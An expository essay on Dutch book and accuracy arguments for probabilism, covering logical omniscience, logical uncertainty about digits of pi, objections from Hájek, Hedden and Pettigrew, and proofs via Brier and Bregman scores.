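# Betting arguments and accuracy arguments for the rationality of bounded reasoners

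## What the two kinds of argument try to justify

Belief comes in degrees, and for about a century philosophers and statisticians have argued over which rules those degrees should obey. They defend such rules mainly by appealing either to the money a rule-breaker stands to lose (a betting argument) or to the distance between a rule-breaker's beliefs and the truth (an accuracy argument). The people who devised these arguments had in mind a reasoner who knows every truth of logic, which no human or machine does.

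*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who knows a method for computing the digits of pi but has never run it as far as the 87,653rd digit. If she has no computer to hand and a friend asks whether that digit is a 7, she will probably put the chance at about one in ten, since there are ten possible digits and she knows nothing that favours one over another. That answer seems sensible, but the usual rules for degrees of belief forbid it.

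### Credences, worlds and the laws of probability

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 70% sure of having switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 that they did. A world, here, is an assignment of true or false to every statement under consideration. The ten statements "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on up to 9 have 1,024 such assignments. Most are absurd, such as the one that makes all ten statements true. Anyone who understands what a digit is will rule out all but the ten worlds in which exactly one statement is true.

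The laws of probability put three constraints on her credences. No credence can be below 0, so she cannot have a credence of −0.1 that the digit is a 7. A statement that is true in every world, such as "the digit is one of the numbers from 0 to 9", must have credence 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences, so if she has 0.1 for a 7 and 0.1 for an 8, she must have 0.2 for "a 7 or an 8".

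Credences that satisfy these laws are coherent, and probabilism is the norm that credences ought to be coherent. An equivalent but more useful definition is that credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) in the worlds considered. For example, if each of the ten worlds has a weight of 0.1, "the digit is a 7" gets a credence of 0.1 because it is true in one world, and "the digit is odd" gets 0.5 because it is true in five.

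Many different assignments of credence are coherent. A reasoner who puts 0.91 on the digit being a 9 and 0.01 on each of the others is exactly as coherent as the one who spreads her credence evenly. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that they would distrust a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that some remote digit was a 9. Most people would too, but the laws of probability give no grounds for that distrust.

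Most of the problems discussed below come from one consequence of the laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls it No Drop: if one statement entails another, credence in the first should not exceed credence in the second. For example, nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. The proof is short. Being a 7 entails being odd, so "the digit is odd" is equivalent to "the digit is a 7, or it is odd and not a 7". Those two alternatives exclude each other, so credence in "odd" equals credence in "7" plus credence in "odd and not a 7", which cannot be negative.

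The laws apply only to credences held at the same time, so a rule for changing credences over time needs a separate argument. Suppose a friend who has looked the digit up tells her that it is odd, and she becomes certain of it. Her earlier credence in a 7 given that the digit is odd was 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2. Conditionalization is the rule that this conditional credence should become her new credence in a 7. The laws don't require her to follow that rule. If on hearing "odd" she became certain that the digit was a 3, her new credences would still be coherent.

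### Why the laws demand omniscience

Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1+1=2" entails that it is, because a statement that could not have been false follows from any statement. By No Drop, she may not be more confident that 1+1=2 than that the digit is a 7. She is certain that 1+1=2, so she must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires her to be certain that it is not. Either way, No Drop rules out her confidence of one in ten. Nine of the ten worlds she considers contradict arithmetic, and once those are excluded, a weighted average over the one remaining world gives every statement a value of one or zero.

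The laws require logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one believes. How much this includes depends on what counts as logic. If worlds need only respect the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not", the requirement covers tautologies but not the digits of pi. Even this weaker requirement can't be met in general, since the truth table for a formula with a hundred different sentence letters has more than 10^30 rows.

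Good (1950) discussed this problem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, using the statement that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. Good thought it natural, at least for betting, to give this statement a probability of about one tenth, but conceded that the book's theory ruled that out. Good therefore weakened an axiom, so that two equivalent statements need have equal probabilities only once the reasoner has *seen* that they are equivalent. Under the weaker axiom, a set of beliefs becomes unreasonable when a contradiction comes to light, whereas under the original theory it was unreasonable all along. Good considered the question practical, since chess players and applied mathematicians constantly save time by assuming something merely because it is very likely. For example, mathematicians may take a sequence to be close to its limit because its last three terms are close together.

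In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth. He asked whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking" or whether the attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question the same year. He called the difficulty entirely general and proposed, in effect, to count as possible every world that the reasoner has not yet ruled out. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals, which relax the law until somebody proves the implication, leave open what the credences should be before then, which is just when a reasoner needs them.

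Her uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what she already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. The output might depend on an input that somebody chose by tossing a coin out of sight, in which case no amount of thought will reveal how the coin landed. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, a person could work out the output by thought alone, given enough time.

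Older papers tend to illustrate logical uncertainty with famous conjectures. *Logical Induction* opens with the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a certain function in number theory equals zero. That example is now out of date, because Levent Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026, written in 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Digits of pi are safer examples, since there will always be more that nobody has computed.

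### Losses, inaccuracy and a view about change

A pragmatic argument defends a norm by showing that breaking it leads to losses in money or utility. The betting version goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and it assumes that a reasoner's credences fix the prices she should accept for bets. If her credence that a digit is a 7 is 0.1, then ten cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is, and she should be glad to buy below that price and sell above it. A theorem then shows that anyone with incoherent credences is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable given those credences but together lose money in every world considered. Since she would have been better off in all those worlds had she refused every bet, proponents conclude that something is irrational about credences that make the bets acceptable. The argument is appealing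 because it ties belief to action and most people mind losing money. The standing objection is that someone who never bets, or never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her, loses nothing. One might also think that losing money is the wrong kind of reason to criticize a belief.

Accuracy arguments avoid this last worry by leaving money out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all of them combine a condition on how to measure the purely epistemic value of a state of belief with a principle from ordinary decision theory, and a theorem connects the two to the norm. The encyclopedia's simplest example concerns plain belief, without degrees. A true belief scores +1, a false one −2, and no belief 0. Someone who believes both that the digit is a 7 and that it is an 8 scores −1 if one of these is true and −4 if neither is. Suspending judgment on both always scores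 0. Believing both is therefore dominated, meaning that some one alternative is better in every world considered, and the decision-theoretic principle rules out choosing dominated options. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument of this kind for probabilism, on the grounds that for any incoherent set of credences, some other set is closer to the truth in every world.

The accuracy argument depends on how beliefs are scored. If a true belief scores +2 and a false one −1, believing both statements earns +1 whenever the digit is a 7 or an 8, so suspending judgment no longer wins in every case and the argument fails. A defender of an accuracy argument must therefore explain why one way of scoring is legitimate and another is not, while a defender of a betting argument can simply count the dollars.

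Both kinds of argument compare options across a set of worlds, and both require omniscience if the set contains only worlds where arithmetic holds. Suppose that the digit is not a 7 and that she buys the ticket for nine cents. She loses nine cents in the only world in the set, which technically makes the purchase a sure loss. Her credence of 0.1 is also dominated, because a credence of 0 would have been closer to the truth in that world. But if the digit had been a 7, the bookmaker would have had to buy the same ticket from her at eleven cents and collect the dollar, so only someone who has already done the computation can tell which side of the bet to take. Likewise, a more accurate credence certainly exists, but she cannot tell whether it is 0 or 1.

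Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism holds that rational belief change need not rest on any statement learned for certain; it is "probabilities all the way down". Conditionalization, by contrast, takes as its input a statement that the reasoner has learned for certain, and an earlier philosopher, C. I. Lewis, had maintained that nothing could be probable unless something was certain. Suppose a reasoner glimpses a digit on a smudged printout. Her credence that it is a 7 rises to 0.6, her credence that it is a 1 rises to 0.3, and the other eight digits share the remaining 0.1. A defender of conditionalization will say that she must have learned something for certain, such as a statement about how the smudge looked. But she may be unable to put any such statement into words, and she very likely had no credence in it before she looked, in which case conditionalization can't be applied.

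Radical probabilism is a view about which norms govern changes in belief. Betting arguments and accuracy arguments are reasons for accepting norms, so radical probabilism is not a rival to them. Someone who holds it can defend it by appeal to betting losses, to accuracy or to both.

### What a bounded reasoner needs from a justification

A bounded reasoner is one with limited time, memory or computing power. These limits can prevent it from representing the world in full detail, as well as from finishing a calculation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. One plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind, so he is uncertain only about which game he is playing. The other is part of the world she is reasoning about, and therefore smaller than it, so she cannot store even one accurate and detailed hypothesis about it, let alone a large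 collection from which to eliminate the false ones. The paper lists logical uncertainty, the problem of combining logic with probability, among the open problems for the second kind of agent.

A useful justification has to give such a reasoner a norm that she can follow but that still constrains her. "Be certain of every truth of arithmetic" is too demanding, because the only way to obey it about the digit is to compute the digit, however long that takes. Good's weakened axiom is easier to follow, since she can usually tell whether she has seen that two statements are equivalent. But it is also rather easy to satisfy. Someone who never looks for equivalences will never violate it, and the reasoner who assigns 0.91 to a 9 doesn't violate it either.

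The justification also has to give the reasoner a reason that matters to her. It is hard to see why she should be troubled by a loss that only a bookmaker who already knows the answer could inflict. But if a bookmaker with no more knowledge or computing power than she has could still take her money every time, she has made a mistake she could have noticed. Similarly, in an accuracy argument, the more accurate credence has to be one she could have found with the time and computing power she had.

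Some philosophers prefer to keep omniscience as an ideal that real people approach as best they can and don't deserve blame for missing. This is reasonable as a view about ideals, but it is a poor guide to how confident to be about the digit. If the digit happens to be a 9, the reasoner who gave a 9 a probability of 0.91 for no reason is closer to the ideal than the one who gave it one in ten.

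## Two credences that sum to 1.2: the betting argument

Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also a credence of 0.6 that it won't. If her credences set the prices she is willing to pay, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.20, but exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so she collects a dollar whatever the weather and loses 20 cents.

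Credences that sum to less than 1 are just as vulnerable. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, describes Cináed, who is 60% confident of rain and 20% confident of no rain. A bookmaker can buy both tickets from Cináed for 80 cents and then collect the dollar whether or not it rains. Whether the sum is above or below 1, the bookmaker's profit is the difference between the sum and 1, multiplied by the stake the bettor accepts.

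### The theorem and its converse

De Finetti's theorem extends this to any finite number of statements. Let c be the list of the reasoner's credences, and let v be the list of truth values in a given world, written as ones and zeros. The bookmaker chooses a list of stakes S, with one stake for each statement, positive if the reasoner buys the ticket and negative if she sells it. On each statement she gains the stake times the truth value minus the credence, so her net gain in that world is S·(v − c), where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". A Dutch book is a choice of S that makes this number negative in every world considered. According to the theorem, such a choice exists exactly when c is not a weighted average of the lists v for those worlds.

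A picture helps with the proof. Plot credence in X along one axis and credence in not-X along the other. The two worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted averages fill the straight line between them. The reasoner is at (0.6, 0.6), which is off the line. Let p be the weighted average nearest to her credences, and let the bookmaker use c − p as the stakes. Now draw the line through p at right angles to c − p (with more statements it is a plane or hyperplane). No world can lie on her side of it, because a small step from p towards that world would then give a weighted average closer to c, and p was already the closest. In algebra, (c − p)·(v − p) is never positive, so

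(c − p)·(v − c) = (c − p)·(v − p) − |c − p|² ≤ −|c − p|² < 0.

The left-hand side is her net result, so she loses in every world. In the example p is (0.5, 0.5), the stakes are 10 cents on each statement, and she loses 2 cents. Stakes ten times as large give the original loss of 20 cents. (The same point p turns up again when the Brier score is the measure of her mistake.)

The converse theorem is that coherent credences allow no Dutch book. If c is a weighted average of the worlds, then the average of her net results, using the same weights, is S·(c − c) = 0, so they can't all be negative. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each published a proof in 1955.

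Proponents of the betting argument often leave out the converse, that coherent people are not open to sure losses. Hájek calls this omission a "gaping loophole" in *Dutch Book Arguments*. Without the converse, coherent people might be open to sure losses too, in which case the losses would be no reason to become coherent. Hájek compares this to the fact that everyone who breaks the laws of probability will eventually die, but so will everyone who keeps them.

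The converse holds only for a finite set of bets that the reasoner places all at once. A coherent reasoner who changes her credences in the wrong way can still lose to a bookmaker who spreads the bets over time. Hájek points out that Dutch book arguments now exist for so many norms that each converse theorem must assume the reasoner obeys all the other norms, and nobody has made clear how to state that assumption.

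### What the loss is meant to reveal

So far this is mathematics about tickets and prices, and concluding that the reasoner is irrational takes a further step. De Finetti shortened that step by defining a degree of belief as a betting price. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, quotes him as saying that definitions without such a tie to measurement remain at the level of "verbal diarrhoea".

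Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing. His main complaint about people who break the laws of probability was that their choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up his earlier psychological reading of the laws and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility.

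Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt later built on Ramsey's complaint. One of the two tickets is bound to pay, so owning both amounts to owning a dollar. The reasoner values this dollar at $1.20 as a pair of tickets but at $1 as a dollar bill. Armendt calls valuing the same thing in two ways "divided-mind inconsistency". His *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) uses the bookmaker only to dramatize this inconsistency, and it doesn't matter whether anyone ever loses money.

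Christensen agrees that the loss is only a symptom but thinks Skyrms is wrong to locate the underlying defect in preferences. Suppose there were creatures with beliefs but no preferences. One that was more confident of P than of "P or Q" would surely be making a mistake, and the mistake couldn't be in its preferences. Christensen also denies that a credence is by definition a disposition to bet. Pettigrew (2019), in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, illustrates this denial with someone who is confident that his partner loves him. He would pay a high price for a bet on it, but he would also feel joy and make plans for the next five years. It is hard to see why his willingness to bet, rather than these other effects, should make his state of mind a credence.

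Christensen instead proposes that a credence "sanctions" a price as fair, other things being equal. If anyone can work out by pure reasoning that the sanctioned prices lead to a loss, something is wrong with the credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* objects that a credence can't sanction any price without some assumption about what the person values. This seems right, so the argument depends more on preferences than Christensen wanted. But he was looking for a link between credences and fair prices that people find plausible before they learn any probability theory, not a knock-down proof. Most people probably do find this link plausible.

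### Absent bookmakers and generous ones

If the argument is about money, it is hard to answer the objection that some people never bet or never meet a clever bookmaker. Hájek compares the mere possibility of a sure loss with the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which exists only for people who go there. Sensible travellers would consider how likely such a death is, not just whether it is possible.

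Forcing the reasoner to bet doesn't help much, because the bookmaker might take the other side. With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, she considers 60 cents a fair price to sell each ticket as well as to buy it. If the bookmaker buys both tickets from her, she takes in $1.20, pays out a dollar and is sure to gain 20 cents. Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". For anyone with incoherent credences, some set of apparently fair bets guarantees a gain. So if the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain seems an equally good reason not to be.

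Hájek's own repair is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent reasoner with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then buy both tickets at 40 cents each, for a sure gain of 20 cents. Everyone can therefore make sure gains, but only incoherent reasoners are open to sure losses. This restores the asymmetry but does not make the loss likely, so a defender of the argument is better off with one of the readings on which the loss is a symptom.

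### From two bets to a package

The reasoner accepts each ticket at 60 cents, but buying both loses money. To conclude that the reasoner will accept the pair, the argument relies on the package principle, that the value of a collection of bets equals the sum of their separate values.

The principle fails in ordinary life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man has four dollars and needs two for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, since he might then have to walk home. In Hájek's example, placing one bet affects the outcome of another. He is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so after betting on Labour he should reconsider whether she is in a good mood. The principle fails even more badly with infinitely many bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), as Hájek reports,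 imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and that God will expel Eve from the garden only if she eats infinitely many of them. Each piece is worth eating whatever else she eats, but eating them all would be a disaster.

A related problem is that a person's credences may not match the prices at which she will bet. A cautious person might buy a ticket only at ten cents below her credence and sell it only at ten cents above. With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, she would pay at most 50 cents for each ticket, or a dollar for a pair that is certain to return a dollar, so a bookmaker could not profit by selling her both. Her credences are still incoherent, but her bets no longer reveal it.

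The usual reply to both problems is to keep the stakes small, so that no bet determines whether anyone gets home. De Finetti did this, although Ramsey had already noticed that people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Another reply is to pay the bets in units of utility, which by definition measure what the person cares about. Hájek thinks this risks circularity. Utilities are usually defined by a theorem about consistent preferences, and that theorem already represents the person as having coherent credences, which makes the Dutch book redundant.

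The package principle seems safe for two tickets on tomorrow's rain at a dollar each. But probabilism is supposed to hold for all credences, including those about spouses and bus fares. As Hájek says, a defender who sets aside the awkward cases no longer has a theorem that covers every violation of the laws of probability.

### Incoherent credences that escape the book

Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that the reasoner should not pay 60 cents for either ticket. Decision theory evaluates an option by multiplying the value of each outcome by her credence in it and adding the results. If she buys the ticket on X for 60 cents, she gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 if it doesn't, and she has a credence of 0.6 in each outcome. The expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60, or −12 cents, so she should refuse. The most she should pay for either ticket is 50 cents. She therefore treats these bets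 exactly as someone with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would, and she refuses the bets in the Dutch book from the start of this case.

Anyone who sets the price at 60 cents is using her credence in X and ignoring her credence in not-X. That is harmless if the two credences sum to 1, but whether they should is the question at issue.

Pettigrew, replying to Hedden, finds that intuitions favour the expected-utility rule in some cases but not in others. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a statement and 0.99 in its negation would be foolish to pay £98 for a ticket worth £100 if the statement is true, and here the expected-utility rule gives the better result. But suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will stay dry, while Dima has a credence of 0.01 in rain and Esther 0.99. By the expected-utility rule, each should pay anything up to the full £100 for a ticket on rain, because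 neither gives any weight to losing. Surely Dima may refuse to pay £99 because she thinks rain very unlikely. Pettigrew more cautiously suggests that an incoherent reasoner may follow either rule, and that credences are already irrational if they *permit* a choice that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative.

Pettigrew also has a bolder reply, which accepts Hedden's rule and doesn't use a Dutch book. He proves that people who maximize expected utility always prefer a dominating option to the one it dominates if and only if their credences are a probability function multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. Credences of 0.6 in X and 0.6 in not-X fail this test, because "X or not-X" would need a credence of 1.2. For example, suppose option A pays $1.10 whatever happens, while option B pays $1.00 if it rains and $1.01 if it doesn't. If the reasoner is certain that it will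 either rain or not, she values A at $1.10. She values B at 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 1.01, or about $1.21, so she chooses B and ends up at least nine cents worse off whether or not it rains. This argument doesn't need the package principle, because she makes only one choice.

Multiplying by a constant still allows someone to have credences of 0.4 in X, 0.4 in not-X and 0.8 in "X or not-X". To rule this out, Pettigrew brings back the old pricing rule only for bets on a statement whose negation has credence 0. Under that rule, someone with these credences would sell a ticket on "X or not-X" for 80 cents and have to pay out a dollar.

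One of Pettigrew's own examples points to a weakness in this argument. With incoherent credences, the result of an expected-utility calculation can depend on how finely one divides up the possibilities. In his example, the same man should bet on rain or against it, depending on whether he also takes the wind into account. The reasoner choosing between A and B could likewise calculate A's value by considering rain and no rain separately. She would get 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.6 × 1.10, or $1.32, and would rightly choose A. But then a guaranteed payment of $1.10 is worth either $1.10 or $1.32 to her, depending on how she describes it, which is what Ramsey complained about. Hedden blames such conflicts on the credences.

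*Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences* (Pruss 2021) defends a different rule for acting on incoherent credences. To value a bet, the reasoner starts with the worst payoff and adds each step up to a better one, multiplied by her credence in doing at least that well. For a 60-cent ticket on X, the worst payoff is −60 cents and she has a credence of 0.6 in doing a dollar better, so the value is zero and the price is fair. The same goes for the ticket on not-X. But once she holds one ticket, buying the other would leave her 20 cents down whether or not X is true. The rule values that outcome at −20 cents, so she turns the second ticket down. She would buy either ticket alone but not both, which violates the package principle.

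The rule requires less of her credences than probabilism does. Contradictions must have credence 0, tautologies must have credence 1, and no statement may have a higher credence than anything it entails, a condition called No Drop. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 meet these requirements. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss explains that, given the first two conditions, the rule always ranks a dominated option below the option that dominates it if and only if No Drop holds. Pruss is assessing how well defenders of incoherent credences can reply, not recommending such credences, and their reply turns out to be fairly good.

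However, *A problem for Level Set Integrals* (Pruss 2020) reports that the rule can go wrong over two successive choices. Someone has a credence of 1/4 in heads and 1/4 in tails. Offered either a dollar for certain or $3 if the coin lands heads, they value the gamble at 75 cents and take the dollar. Offered the same choice with tails, they take the dollar again. They end up with $2, but the two gambles together would have paid $3 for certain.

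A commenter on a blog post by Pruss (2019) asked whether people who know their credences are inconsistent would do better to fix them than to calculate with them. They would, if they had time. But repairs take computation, and someone who has to decide within a minute may reasonably want a safe way to use the credences she has. No Drop is a more serious limitation for her. In the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi, if the only worlds considered are those in which arithmetic holds, No Drop alone requires certainty about the digit, so Pruss's rule doesn't help a reasoner who is unsure of it.

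### The worlds in which the loss is sure

This case assumes only two possible worlds, one with rain and one without, because "it will rain" and "it won't rain" obviously can't both be true. The case changes if the two sentences are long formulas, F and G, where G is equivalent to the negation of F but it takes a week of computation to find this out. The reasoner has a credence of 0.6 in each. For all she can tell, both might be true or both false, so she considers four worlds. Her credences are coherent over these four worlds, since they result from giving a weight of 0.6 to the world where both formulas are true and 0.4 to the world where both are false. By the converse theorem, there is no Dutch book against her.

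If she buys both tickets at 60 cents each, she sees a 0.6 chance of gaining 80 cents and a 0.4 chance of losing $1.20, which is a fair bet by her own credences. She will in fact lose 20 cents, but only a bookmaker who has spent the week computing knows that.

The formal definitions stipulate what counts as a sure loss. For example, *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that loses in every row of the truth table, so a loss can be sure even if nobody has had time to write out the table. Hájek says explicitly that the argument's standard of rationality is an ideal for logically omniscient agents. He also asks whether someone who values two equivalent sentences differently is inconsistent or has merely failed to notice that they are equivalent.

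The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether a "sure" loss could mean a foreseeable one. If so, the reasoner with the two formulas faces no sure loss until somebody has done the computation, and the betting argument gives her no reason to change her credences before then. If a sure loss means a loss in every world that logic allows, she has faced one from the start. For statements that go beyond truth tables and use "all" and "some", she could not rely on any general procedure to warn her, because no procedure can decide whether every such statement is a logical truth.

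## The same two credences scored for accuracy

The reasoner who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain has a problem even if she never bets. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between her credences and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), and lower scores are better. If it rains, her credence in rain is off by 0.4 and her credence in no rain by 0.6, so she scores 0.16 + 0.36, or 0.52. If it stays dry, the errors swap and her score is the same. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, she would score 0.50 either way. The pair (0.5, 0.5) therefore dominates (0.6, 0.6), and she can work this out without knowing whether it will rain.

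Other pairs dominate hers too. For example, (0.55, 0.55) is still incoherent but scores 0.505 in both worlds. Among coherent pairs, only those with a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 do better than hers whether or not it rains. The pair (0.6, 0.4), which keeps her credence in rain and changes the other to make the pair coherent, does not dominate hers, because it scores 0.32 if it rains but 0.72 if it doesn't.

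### The nearest coherent credences

The general result uses the same geometry as the proof of the Dutch book theorem. Her credences are the point c, a world is a point v, and p is the point nearest to c among the weighted averages of the worlds. Her Brier score in that world is |v − c|², the squared distance from her credences to the truth.

Consider the triangle with corners c, p and v. As that proof showed, its angle at p is at least a right angle. The side opposite such an angle is always the longest, so v is further from c than from p. In algebra,

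|v − c|² = |v − p|² + |c − p|² − 2(c − p)·(v − p) ≥ |v − p|² + |c − p|²,

since (c − p)·(v − p) is never positive. Moving from c to p therefore lowers the Brier score by at least |c − p|² in every world. In the example p is (0.5, 0.5) and the improvement is 0.02. (The proof assumes that adopting p wouldn't itself change which statements are true.)

Coherent credences can't be beaten in this way. If c is a weighted average of the worlds, then under the same weights the average Brier score of any rival q exceeds c's by |q − c|². A rival that did at least as well as c in every world would have an average no higher than c's, so it would have to be c itself.

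If the bookmaker sets stakes of 2(c − p), the bookmaker's profit in each world equals the amount by which holding p instead of c would have improved the reasoner's Brier score, plus |c − p|². In this example, the stakes are 20 cents on each statement, and the reasoner loses four cents.

### From a fine to a measure of accuracy

De Finetti already had the result for squared errors, but he and Savage used it in an argument about money. They imagined a miser who receives a dollar for naming a number for each of several statements and must then repay part of it, depending on the squared errors. In Joyce's example (*A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, 1998), the miser names 0.6 for X and 0.2 for not-X. He repays the average of the two squared errors, in dollars, which is 10 cents if X is true and 50 cents if it is false. Naming 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved him a penny in both cases.

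Joyce thought that this gave the miser a reason to name coherent numbers but didn't explain what is wrong with incoherent *beliefs*. He quotes Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, who had objected that a sure loss of money "just isn't epistemologically relevant to the truth of those beliefs". Joyce instead treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value. Following Jeffrey, he distinguishes a guess, which is either right or wrong, from an estimate, which is better the closer it is to the actual value. If a baseball player gets five hits, two and three are equally wrong as guesses, but three is the better estimate. So someone who cares about the truth should want her credences to be as close to the truth values as possible, whether or not she will ever act on them.

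This change makes one part of the argument harder, because Joyce has to show that his formula measures inaccuracy. Otherwise, someone who cares about the truth has no reason to minimize it. De Finetti and Savage could choose any formula for the fine, since a miser wants to pay less under all of them.

He sets six conditions on measures of inaccuracy rather than choosing a single formula, and proves that under any measure that meets them, some coherent credences dominate each incoherent set. Four of the conditions are fairly mild. Inaccuracy must change continuously and grow without limit as credences move away from the truth. It must depend only on the credences and the truth values. Moving one credence closer to the truth, with the rest unchanged, must reduce inaccuracy. Two sets of credences that miss the truth by the same amounts must be equally inaccurate.

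The third of these excludes calibration, which some philosophers had proposed as a measure of how well credences fit the facts. If someone's credences are calibrated, half of the statements she believes to degree 0.5 are true, and likewise for other degrees. Suppose two of four statements are true, and she has a credence of 0.5 in all four. She is perfectly calibrated. If she changes her credences to 1 in both truths, and to 0.1 and 0 in the falsehoods, she gets closer to the truth on every statement but is no longer perfectly calibrated.

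Joyce's last two conditions concern mixtures of credences. If two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either, and compromises that lean equally far towards one or the other must be equally accurate. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, objects that neither condition is plausible and that the proof fails without them. Joyce defends the halfway condition by saying that if a change in someone's credences does not improve accuracy, a second change of the same size in the same direction should not improve it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) explains Maher's objection that this defence shows only that the halfway set must be no less accurate than the original two, not that it must be more accurate.

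Nothing in Joyce's defence rules out measuring inaccuracy as the sum of the plain errors, without squaring. On this measure, the credences (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7) all score exactly 1, whether or not it rains. Any pair's scores in the two worlds add up to 2, so no pair can beat (0.6, 0.6), or any other pair, in both.

### Strict propriety

A defender of the accuracy argument therefore needs a reason to reject this measure, which is called absolute error. The usual reason is that it is not strictly proper. A score is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects her own credences to score better than any others.

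Someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 expects it to have a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. She expects a credence of 0.65 to score 0.2425, which is worse. In general, someone with credence p expects a credence of x to score (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest only when x equals p. With absolute error, she expects 0.48 from her own credence, 0.47 from 0.65 and 0.40 from being certain of rain. If she cared about accuracy in this sense, she ought to become certain of rain without learning anything about the weather.

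With three statements, absolute error can even be lower for incoherent credences than for coherent ones. In an example from *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017), somebody draws a ball from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball comes out, credences of one third in each colour have a total error of 4/3, while credences of zero in all three have a total error of 1.

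In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that strict propriety can replace Joyce's conditions on mixtures. Their theorem covers every score that is strictly proper, continuous and additive, where "additive" means that the total is the sum of the scores for the separate statements. Under any such score, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. For example, if E entails F, credences of 0.95 in E and 0.55 in F violate No Drop. Under the Brier score, credences of 0.6 in E and 0.9 in F are more accurate in all three possible worlds.

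Their proof replaces squared distance with another kind of gap. For each credence x, let φ(x) be *minus* the score that someone with that credence expects. If the score is strictly proper, the graph of φ is a curve that bends upwards everywhere, so it lies above each of its tangents. Draw the tangent at x, and measure the gap between the curve and the tangent at 1 if the statement is true, or at 0 if it is false. Up to a constant, that gap is the score. For the Brier score φ(x) is x² − x, and the gap is just the squared error. Mathematicians call such a gap a Bregman divergence. It need not be symmetric, as a distance is, but each incoherent c still has a nearest coherent p, and for every world v

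gap(v, c) ≥ gap(v, p) + gap(p, c).

This replaces the inequality for the obtuse triangle, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The proof covers the logarithmic score, among others. For each proposition, the penalty under that score is minus the natural logarithm of the credence if the proposition is true, or of one minus the credence if it is false. In both worlds, the total penalty is 1.427 for (0.6, 0.6) and 1.386 for (0.5, 0.5).

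Later work showed that additivity is unnecessary. Pettigrew announced a theorem without it, but his proof was faulty, and Pruss and Michael Nielsen each supplied a correct one. Strict propriety isn't necessary either. Euclidean distance from the truth, which is the square root of the Brier score, is not strictly proper. Someone with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 expects them to be about 0.25 from the truth, but expects (1, 0) to be only about 0.14 from it. Yet taking square roots never changes which of two scores is lower, so (0.5, 0.5) still dominates (0.6, 0.6). Strict propriety does give a principled reason for rejecting absolute error.

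### Accuracy as average success in betting

The betting argument and the accuracy argument rule out exactly the same credences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, note that de Finetti reached the same concept of coherence by both routes, and they give conditions under which other strictly proper scores also lead to it. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connects the two more directly by introducing a method for comparing forecasters that includes both proper scores and simple choices between two actions as special cases.

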